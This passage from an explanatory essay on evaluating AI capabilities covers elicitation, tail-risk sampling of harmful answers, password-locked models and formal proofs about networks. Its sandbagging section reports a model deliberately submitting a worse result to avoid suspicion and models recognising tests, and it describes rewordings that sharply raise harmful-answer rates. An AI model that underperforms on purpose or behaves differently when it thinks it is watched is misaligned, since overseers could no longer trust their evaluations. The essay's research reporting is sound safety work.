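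In another case, the model has to learn many separate facts. Say there are 100 of them, each with eight possible answers, and every training example uses one fact at random. A fact costs 3 bits the first time it comes up and nothing afterwards. After ten examples, the answers have cost about 28.5 bits in total. But the model still doesn't know some 90 of the facts, so ten new questions would cost it about 27.1 bits, and EDL is only the difference, 1.4 bits. Donoway and colleagues' formula for this case, with these numbers, is 300 × [1 − (1 + *n*/100) × e^(−*n*/100)]. It gives the figures for teaching below:

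| Training examples | Choosing a known method: total bits | Bits per example | Learning 100 facts: total bits | Bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 79 | 0.79 |
| 179 | 3 | 0.02 | 160 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 300 | 0.30 |

The total information is small when training brings out a latent capability, and the information per example falls from the start. When training teaches a new capability, the total is large, and the information per example rises until the model has seen most of the facts, then falls.

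The difference shows up in real models too. *Bits That Count* measured EDL across several model families and kinds of task, and found that bringing out a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level. In many cases a few bits from a single example were enough to bring it out. One experiment that Donoway and colleagues describe varied the supposed cause directly, by teaching a model a skill, such as multiplication, before training it on a task that needed the skill. The task then showed the pattern of a latent capability, and the information required fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

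*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured outside help by the number of values that training could change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen values recovered up to half of the improvement that came from training the whole model, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 values can hold no more information than about 200 characters of text. That seems too little to teach a model a complex skill from nothing, so most of the ability was probably there already. This would also explain how people have brought out latent capabilities long after a model's release, as Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game*.

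EDL is a limited fix. Its value depends on the training procedure, so comparisons are fair only if the procedure stays the same. It measures how much a model's predictions improved, not how the model makes them. It applies to supervised training, where every example has a correct answer. To handle Qiu and colleagues' network, an evaluator would also need to count the information in the prompt.

A small amount of information can still contain the whole method. A program for addition is short, so by this standard a universal network is always close to being able to add. The difference between latent and taught capabilities is therefore a matter of degree, and simple methods will always fall near the latent end. A limit on outside help also has to come with a limit on computing, because a short prompt can describe a method that is correct but impractical. "Try every possible divisor" is a complete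 recipe for factoring a 300-digit number, but it could take 10^150 divisions.

### A question with a definite answer

The question becomes well posed once someone fixes a list of tasks, a required success rate, and limits on computing and outside information. The question is then which of those tasks the model can do at that rate within those limits. For example, the list might be 500 known kinds of security flaw, with a required success rate of one in two. The limits might be an hour of computing per flaw and a prompt of at most 1,000 characters that any non-expert could write.

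How to treat combinations like those in *When Skills Fail to Compose* also depends on the budget. The model can reliably move a digit and then swap pairs if the budget allows two runs and software to pass the result between them, but not if it allows only one run.

With these limits, there is a fact about what belongs in the set, whether or not anyone can find it out. The vocabulary contains finitely many tasks, and there are finitely many prompts below any given length. Even 100 bits of help, about a dozen characters, allow more than 10^30 prompts. But the listing question is now a long series of yes-or-no questions, and the ceiling question is what the best performance is under any permitted help.

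Raising the limits can add capabilities to the set but never remove them, since nobody has to use the extra help. An evaluator who shows that a model can do a task with a short prompt has therefore shown that it can do the task under any more generous limit. If an evaluator could show that a model cannot do a task even with 10,000 training examples, that would also show that it cannot do the task with fewer. How generous the limits should be depends on the resources available to people who might misuse the model.

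A fixed vocabulary leaves out whatever nobody thought to include, such as Barnett and Thiergart's biological threat that no human has considered. A broader vocabulary could avoid this by including, for example, every task that a computer program of at most 1,000 characters can mark within a minute. That set is finite and contains a great many tasks that nobody has imagined. But almost all of them would be meaningless, and a complete list of the ones a model can do would be far too long for anyone to search for the few that matter.

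## What tests of behaviour can and cannot establish

Before testing, an evaluator sets the tasks, the required success rate and the limits on outside help. If the tests are a fair sample, the evaluator can then use simple arithmetic to determine what repeated failure rules out.

### What a clean record rules out

If a model shows some behaviour with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of a clean record, in which the behaviour never appears, is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, evaluators exclude any value of *p* that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. This excludes values above about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)^*n* is close to e^−3, or 5%. Three hundred clean trials therefore put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, which agrees with Kaur's figure of 299. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators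 require the same rule for setting an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had.

The number of trials grows in proportion to the rarity of the behaviour:

| Rate to exclude | Clean trials needed | Occurrences a day at that rate, with 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 100 |
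| 1 in 100,000,000 | 300 million | 1 |

One person would need almost six years without a break to read the answers from 3 million trials at one minute each. If the true rate is one in a million, the public would encounter the behaviour about once every 15 minutes.

Like the results of the hundred tests for lying, these limits apply to what a model tends to do and hardly at all to what it can do. A model that does something once in a million ordinary prompts may still do it every time it is given one particular prompt, which people who want to misuse the model could find and share.

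### Rare answers to the same request

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. They first generated one answer to each request by choosing the most likely word at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

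| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even for a model that always refused. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make errors.

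Since 10,000 answers to every request are expensive, they also developed a shortcut based on importance sampling, an established statistical method for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity, and this version gives harmful answers often. For each harmful answer, they calculate how likely the original model was to write exactly that text, compared with the unsafe version. With *k* sampled answers, the estimate is:

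rate = (1/*k*) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of P(answer | original) / P(answer | unsafe version)

For example, suppose that half of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and that each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original is then one in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original would probably have included no harmful ones. In the experiments, the shortcut matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers.

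The method needs access to the weights, and the experiments covered only single exchanges with small models. It can also fail if the original model is harmful in some way that the unsafe version almost never is.

The estimates depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording. With the most effective rewording, the chance was 28%. An evaluator who tried only the original wording, however many times, would have had almost no warning of this.

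### Forecasting from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare behaviour from tests too small to show it. For each query in a small test, they estimate the probability, however small, that it produces the behaviour. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one among many more queries.

The prediction relies on a regularity in the data. If the highest probability is e^−*x*, each tenfold increase in the number of queries tends to multiply *x* by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of e^−8, or 0.03%, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of e^−4, or 1.8%. Halving *x* again for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of e^−2, or 14%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and e^−1, or 37%, for the worst of 100,000.

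Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get Claude models to explain how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten 72% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. These large ratios mostly involved tiny probabilities, because the researchers were measuring the chance that a model would write one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment, they counted any answer that contained a key fact, and the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

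Forecasting too little risk is the dangerous kind of error, because it makes a model look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues' method, which fits a curve to the worst queries, made this error 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. They also found that the total risk can be high even if no single query is likely to work, because an attacker can keep trying.

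The method assumes that later queries are of the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new applications for it. They also checked forecasts for no more than 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A model tested on 1,000 queries could be used 100 million times a day, which is 100,000 times as many.

Angell and colleagues improved on one part of this by estimating the chance of *any* harmful answer rather than the chance of the exact sentence. They accurately forecast the worst cases in a set of queries they had held back, but that set was only about twice the size of the one they measured. They also split the queries at random, so rewordings of the same request would usually have ended up in both sets.

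### What untested tasks leave open

Forecasts work only if tested and untested queries have something in common. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) proves that an evaluator can know little without that assumption.

In Liu's theorem, a system chooses between two actions on every task, and an evaluator wants to reconstruct its whole decision rule. Each task has a weight, which is its share of the workload. The evaluator may run *m* tests, can choose each one in light of earlier results, and gets exact answers. The error is the average gap, over the whole workload, between the true probability of an action and the evaluator's reconstruction. Even with the best strategy, the worst-case error is:

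error = ½ × the share of the workload outside the *m* most common tasks

If 20 tasks make up 80% of the workload, for example, an evaluator can test each of them once and assume a fifty-fifty chance of each action on the remaining 20%. That assumption is off by at most half, whatever the system does, so the error over the whole workload is at most 10%.

More elaborate tests that combine several tasks can't do better. Suppose a test covers two tasks and the result shows only that the system got exactly one right. The evaluator can't tell which one. Liu shows that a similar ambiguity remains whichever *m* tests the evaluator chooses. Two decision rules exist that give identical results on all of them but take opposite actions on almost all of the remaining workload, so no reconstruction based on those results can be close to both.

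The result is worst for an idealised open-ended workload, in which no single task makes up a measurable share of the total. The worst-case error then stays at one half, however many tests the evaluator runs. The evaluator could do equally well by running no tests and assuming a fifty-fifty chance on every task.

The proof is sound, but it makes the strong assumption that nothing links one task to another. A real model uses the same weights for every task, and a model that gets a thousand random sums right will probably get the next one right. Liu's theorem is also about reconstructing the whole decision rule. A few hundred random tests can still give a good estimate of an average success rate, as they did in *Skill-Mix*. But to draw conclusions about particular untested tasks, an evaluator needs a reason to think that the model handles them the same way as the tested ones.

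### Training a model to reveal what it can do

Rather than wait for a rare behaviour to appear, evaluators can search for it by optimising prompts or training the model further. Jones and colleagues object that evaluators may find behaviour too rare to matter in practice, or miss behaviour by searching in the wrong place. Only the second objection matters much for determining what a model *can* do.

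To know how often a search misses hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know about. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Most of the models had about 7 billion weights. The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

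Training on good demonstrations usually recovered the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. The exam questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one kind of problem also tended to recover performance on other kinds, even in models that had a different password for each. The main exception was explaining mistakes in code, where performance improved quickly but never reached the level seen with the password.

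Poor demonstrations were much less effective. When the researchers trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the hidden level, however many answers they used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which tested for dangerous abilities by training the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

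The researchers also tried training without demonstrations, in case an evaluator can recognise a good answer but can't write one. In one method, a locked model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 each time. This recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and explain mistakes. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model was imitating a weak model that almost never got a problem right, so there were few correct answers to learn from.

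A password is a simple switch, and abilities hidden for other reasons may depend on context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained most of their models specifically to be good at the task, which may have made the ability easier to bring out. In an experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those locked afterwards, though all could eventually be unlocked.

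Later work has mostly supported training as the strongest method. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues built models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. Prompting still worked on multiple-choice questions, but only further training worked on a coding task. *Bits That Count* suggests that training is also the strongest method for latent capabilities that nobody had deliberately hidden.

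If a model still fails a task after training on good demonstrations of it, that is fairly strong evidence that it lacks the ability. Success is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model the ability. Barnett and Thiergart's objection still applies to skills that humans lack, because nobody can demonstrate them.

### Models that may recognise a test

Password-locked models perform badly because researchers trained them to. A more advanced model might do so without being trained to, if it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and deliberately performing badly is called sandbagging.

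Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the abilities and safety of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a search for sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. Of these, 597 came from biology tests of a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so that ordinary refusals would not hide what it could do. The other 403 came from non-biological tests of the final model. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored all the transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate error or low effort. A researcher then read the 20 transcripts or excerpts with suspicious scores and found one that showed behaviour related to sandbagging.

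In that case the model had found the correct answers to the test data. It wrote in its reasoning that a near-perfect result would look suspicious, and it submitted a less accurate one that still passed easily. Anthropic does not consider this a central example of sandbagging, because the model's stated aim was to avoid suspicion of cheating, not to seem less capable. But Anthropic found the pattern concerning and had not seen it in similar tests of earlier Claude models. In four other transcripts the model lowered its own score for a better reason, which was that it had found a way to cheat and decided not to use it.

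Anthropic calls this search "lightweight". A person read only what the grader had flagged, so one doubtful case in 1,000 suggests that sandbagging was rare, but only if the grader caught nearly every instance. The grader could look for signs of sandbagging in the transcript, but a deliberately wrong answer may leave none.

Anthropic was also cautious about related conclusions. It had "moderate" confidence that the model could not keep secrets well enough to get through its safety assessment undetected. It was not more confident partly because the tests did not closely match the situations of interest, and partly because it had not trained the model on the specific tasks, which left some risk of sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that such training would have been one of the best ways to reduce that risk.

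The wiki jc-aiwiki quotes the same system card's estimate of evaluation awareness: in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The estimate comes from an analysis of the model's internal activity, so it can include suspicions that the model never put into words and that tests of behaviour alone would miss.

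A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as usual. But suppose it always behaved well when suspicious, and was suspicious in a random 29% of 300 tests that found no bad behaviour. The other 213 tests would still limit the rate of bad behaviour to at most 1.4%, compared with 1% if all 300 counted. The problem is much worse if suspicion is concentrated in the most important tests. A request for help with a weapon probably looks more like a test than a request for a recipe does. If the model recognised every test of some dangerous behaviour and behaved well in response, running more of the same tests would not help.

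### The attack on HAWK

A model that makes a full effort can still fail because the test is too short. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer check, for example, that a website is authentic. The model's earlier tests had not shown that it could find such an attack.

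HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Several AI agents worked on it together, with access to published research and mathematical software. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

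In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had called the model "strikingly capable" at computer security. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* reported that the model had found flaws in cryptography libraries (collections of encryption software), among other places. Those flaws were programming errors, as Anthropic explained in July, whereas the weakness in HAWK was in the mathematics. The tests in the system card's section on hacking did not include finding a new mathematical weakness in a cryptographic scheme.

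The system card described the results from outside testers as lower bounds. The model's performance was still improving when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process, and Anthropic expected further improvement with a higher limit. Readers of the April documents therefore had good reason not to treat the test results as the most the model could do, although the documents did not predict the attack on HAWK.

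Evaluators would not have spent $100,000 on one problem in a routine test. One of the benchmarks in the system card has 1,507 tasks, and the model attempted each of them once. At the price of the HAWK attack, those attempts would have cost about $150 million. A single failed run would also have been weak evidence that the model could not mount the attack. To rule out a one-in-ten success rate with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need 29 runs that all failed, which would cost $2.9 million for a single cryptographic scheme.

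A model can also fail a test because it doesn't really attempt the task. In a second project, Anthropic asked the model to improve attacks on a weakened version of AES, a widely used method of encryption. The model ended its first runs by reporting that there was nothing easy to find, and a routine evaluation would have recorded a failure. The researcher told it that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible. After several more messages of this kind and several days of work, the model found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, runs in which a model doesn't really attempt a task are not evidence that it lacks the ability.

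One success against HAWK would not establish that Mythos Preview can reliably find such attacks. But Anthropic reports that the model also found practical attacks on shortened versions of two ciphers, LEA and Serpent, so the HAWK result was probably not a fluke. Anthropic attributes all these attacks to the same model it had described in April. The model probably had the ability then, but the April tests had not given it enough time or the right instructions to show it.

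## What a full account of a small network makes provable

The best way to predict how a model will handle untested tasks would be to use a description of its mechanism that is complete enough to work out its answer to any input. Researchers have produced nearly complete descriptions of a few very small networks and have turned some of those descriptions into mathematical proofs.

### Adding numbers on a circle

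Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a small transformer that adds whole numbers modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). In this arithmetic, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions (113 × 113) and kept the rest for testing.

The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the others, which means that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Millière and Rathkopf's example of hidden competence came from small networks like this one, in which the general method was forming before the test results improved. By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method:

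1. The network turns each number into a position on a circle.
2. It combines the positions of *a* and *b* into the position of *a* + *b*, using trigonometric identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Going past a full turn leads back to the start, as arithmetic modulo 113 requires.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

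Here *k* is the number of steps, each 1/113 of a turn, between neighbouring numbers on the circle. On a single circle, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, so the two are hard to tell apart. The network widens the gap by adding the scores from five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

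The formula depends only on *a* + *b* − *c*, so it picks the right answer for all 12,769 pairs, including about 8,900 that the network never saw in training. Anyone who knows the formula can predict the network's answer to a new question without running the network. The evidence that the network uses this method is strong. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

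Still, a formula that accounts for 95% of the variation is not a proof, since the other 5% could change some answers. That gap doesn't matter here, because anyone can check all 12,769 questions by running the network. An explanation of one network may also not carry over to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings can produce quite different mechanisms for the same task, though it argues that a more abstract description covers them.

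### From an explanation to a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether an explanation of a network could replace most of the checking. Their networks read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible sequences are few enough to check them all and compare the performance a proof guarantees with the network's actual performance.

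These networks are single-layer transformers, which give each number in the sequence a share of attention and then add up the numbers' contributions, weighted by those shares. Gross and colleagues found that each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and that the network mostly copies whatever it attends to. Given 5, 40, 41 and 12, it puts about 77% of its attention on 41 and 23% on 40, so it outputs 41.

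A proof, as Gross and colleagues use the term, combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program calculates a percentage from a network's weights, and the argument shows that, for any network of this design, the percentage is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a minimum accuracy for it. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

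The longest proof runs the network on every sequence and gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. A proof that checks nothing can guarantee only that accuracy is at least 0%. Understanding the network's mechanism allows proofs that are shorter than the full check but still guarantee an accuracy above 0%.

The first shortcut uses the way attention mixes contributions. If the network gets certain simpler sequences right, it must also get their mixtures right. To certify 10, 20, 40, 30, the program checks sequences such as 10, 10, 40, 30 and 20, 20, 40, 30, which keep the largest and last numbers and repeat one of the others. The last number matters because the network gives its answer from that position. The network hardly uses the order of the other numbers, so the program can assume the worst order without lowering the guaranteed accuracy much. This proof takes about 4 million times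 fewer operations than checking every sequence, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy.

A shorter proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. The program groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the most harmful contribution from any of them, so it doesn't have to check each one separately. This lowers the guarantee to 70.2%.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
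|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last reduction in computation looks modest because the vocabulary has only 64 numbers. If it doubled to 128, running every sequence would take about 32 times as much computation, checking the simpler sequences about 8 times as much, and the shortest proofs about 4 times as much.

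A guarantee of 95.3% means that the program certified about 16 million sequences and counted the other 790,000 as failures, although the network gets nearly all of those right too. The gap arises because the proof has to assume the most damaging behaviour for every part the explanation leaves out. The cruder method in the table, for example, finds the worst case for two parts of the calculation separately, even when both depend on the same number. One worst case may need that number to be 3 and the other 60, which can't happen in any real sequence.

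Small unexplained errors can also add up. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors of size 1, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 10, but a proof that doesn't include the reason they cancel has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified each of the matrices that determine attention. The real error was small, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short, human-readable explanation of why such errors cancel. If they are right, the problem should get worse in leading models, which have many more layers.

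The pattern held across 102 proof strategies and 151 networks with different random starting points. The researchers also checked the approach on 604 more networks with various sequence lengths. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites follow-up work from 2024 and 2025, and treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations, on the grounds that a better explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof.

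These guarantees are minimums, so they prove that a network *can* do something. The same kind of proof would work for any exactly defined score, including a count of failures, and a proven minimum number of failures could set an upper limit on a capability. But nobody has done this for a network that resembles a chatbot, and the limit would hold only for the inputs and background conditions the proof covered.

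### Guarantees about parts of a network

Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a part of the network said to carry out a particular computation. They usually test a proposed circuit by disabling everything else and checking on sample inputs that the output stays about the same. The output could still change on inputs they didn't test.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace the samples with a proof. They use a verifier, a program that looks for violations of a stated property or proves that there are none. It certifies that the circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full network's for *every* image close enough to one of a chosen set of examples. They also prove that the circuit still matches the full network for every value the disabled parts could take over a whole range of inputs, rather than fixing those parts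 at an arbitrary or average value, as researchers normally do.

They also prove that circuits are small, in several senses. Their algorithms remove one component at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds. The number of proof attempts needed to reach a circuit from which no single component can be removed can grow with the square of the number of components, so 1,000 components could require on the order of a million attempts. Even then, removing two components together might leave a smaller circuit that works.

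The experiments used image-recognition networks that are standard test cases in verification research and far smaller than leading language models. Circuits found by sampling stopped matching the full network after tiny changes to the image, which is a good reason to distrust sampled evidence about circuits. But the new guarantees establish only that a circuit matches the full network on images close to the chosen examples. Someone still has to work out what the circuit computes, and the network may do something else entirely on other images.

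### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, is working on an alternative to proof that it calls a heuristic argument. This kind of argument treats unexplained parts as unrelated until someone finds a connection, instead of assuming the worst about them. It would put the total of those 100 small errors at about 10, though such an estimate can be wrong.

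The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which is true for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10^18. Random testing would need about 10^18 inputs to detect it, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. However, the conditions may not be independent. If a single phrase triggers all three, the true chance could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

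ARC therefore wants to give its algorithm an explanation that identifies such connections. The explanation needn't make sense to a person, and could be as long as the network's list of weights. ARC would consider the algorithm successful if it estimated a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. ARC conjectures that an algorithm that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained ones, because training creates structure that the algorithm can use.

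The aim is to catch behaviour that tests would miss. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a model could pass any number of tests today if none of them simulated that date.

ARC's early experiments were on transformers with one to four layers. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared two approaches. One searches for inputs that trigger a rare output, then corrects for having searched, much as Angell and colleagues later did with an unsafe version of a model. The other, which is closer to ARC's long-term aim, extrapolates from the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and doesn't need to find a trigger. In one of the models, both extrapolation methods did better than a constant guess but worse than both search methods. The average error scores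 were 2.2 and 3.3 for search, 3.8 and 5.8 for extrapolation, and 6.5 for the constant guess.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that search and extrapolation both have problems with the rarest outputs. Search often finds no trigger and so puts the probability at zero, while extrapolation tends to overestimate it. For a safety test, zero is the more dangerous mistake. The paper proposes splitting a rare event into stages and multiplying their probabilities. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages, each with an easily measured one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has happened.

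The Alignment Research Center's strongest result so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network without running it. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes how the algorithm starts with the averages of the inputs and how they vary together, among other statistics, and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations for the same accuracy. The advantage was even greater for rare events. With about as much computation as a million samples would take, it could sometimes estimate a one-in-100-million probability to within 30%. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) contains the proofs.

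But these networks had random weights and no training, so they had no skills to discover. The algorithm ignores the more complicated relationships between units, and training can make those relationships important. ARC calls the result part of the "base case" and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. As of 2025, it had made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained, but had not solved even that case. It has also offered more than $150,000 in prizes for better estimation methods, according to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*. *Returning to ARC*, a post by the organisation's returning executive director, describes its programme as "an ambitious bet", which seems fair.

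### Whether AI can make proofs cheap

Gross and colleagues devised their strategies by hand for a network with one layer. AI might do the same work for larger networks. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because a small, trustworthy program can check every step. If the model makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again.

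This has already happened for ordinary software. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Two of the researchers, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, had led the work on compact proofs. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OSS-Fuzz looks for bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

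Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements and proved them for every input up to a set size. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that the proofs covered 239 entry points and ran to about 180 million lines, which a separate program checked. One of the bugs found was in an image decoder and appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. The guarantees hold only for the stated properties and under the stated assumptions, which include a simulated operating system and programs that do one thing at a time.

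Proofs about very large AI models are possible too, if the claim is narrow enough. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves that a particular model generated a particular reply. It works on a model with 400 billion weights, and checking the proof of a typical request takes about 17 seconds. But each proof covers one completed calculation and doesn't show what the model would do with a different prompt.

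Making proofs easier to write would help with neural networks if the missing explanations exist and people have been too slow to find them, because AI could search through far more strategies than Gross and colleagues' 102. It would help much less if errors cancel for no reason that anyone can state briefly. Software is also easier to prove things about because programmers usually organise it so that other people can follow it, and ordinary training doesn't require that of a network.

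### What a proof about weapons would have to state

Even if proofs were unlimited and effortless, someone would still have to decide what to prove. A formal specification states the desired property precisely enough for a computer to work with. In the software project, the fuzzing tests already provided most of the specification. Comparing addresses shows whether a program has written outside its allotted memory.

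Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in making this argument, but an experiment at Anthropic is consistent with it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by trying to write informal proofs that the code was correct. It found 8 when it had to infer from the code what rule the program should obey, and all 21 when the researchers told it the rule.

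For a capability such as helping someone design a weapon, nobody has a rule to supply. A first attempt at one might be:

*For every prompt of at most 10,000 word-pieces, the probability that the model's answer helps someone design a weapon is less than one in a billion.*

Most of this is precise. The set of prompts is finite, and the weights and sampling method determine the probability of each answer. But no known formula can correctly determine whether a given text "helps someone design a weapon". That depends on what the reader already knows and could easily find elsewhere, and on whether the design would work. Much of the chemistry that helps people design weapons also helps them make medicines.

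A developer could substitute something that a computer can calculate. A list of forbidden phrases would be easy to specify, but a model could give the same help in other words. A better substitute is a second AI model that classifies answers as dangerous or safe. The developer would then try to prove that the first model almost never produces an answer that the classifier flags. That would be worth knowing, but the proof would be about the classifier's verdicts, including its mistakes. The Alignment Research Center's proposal depends on a detector of this kind, and the center acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it.

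The rest of the statement is also too narrow. A user could split a dangerous project into twenty questions, each with a harmless answer. The specification would have to cover whole conversations, tools, repeated attempts and, if the weights are public, further training. These additions can be written down, but each one makes the proof harder. Deciding which to include requires foresight, and Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that even designers of ordinary software cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using it.

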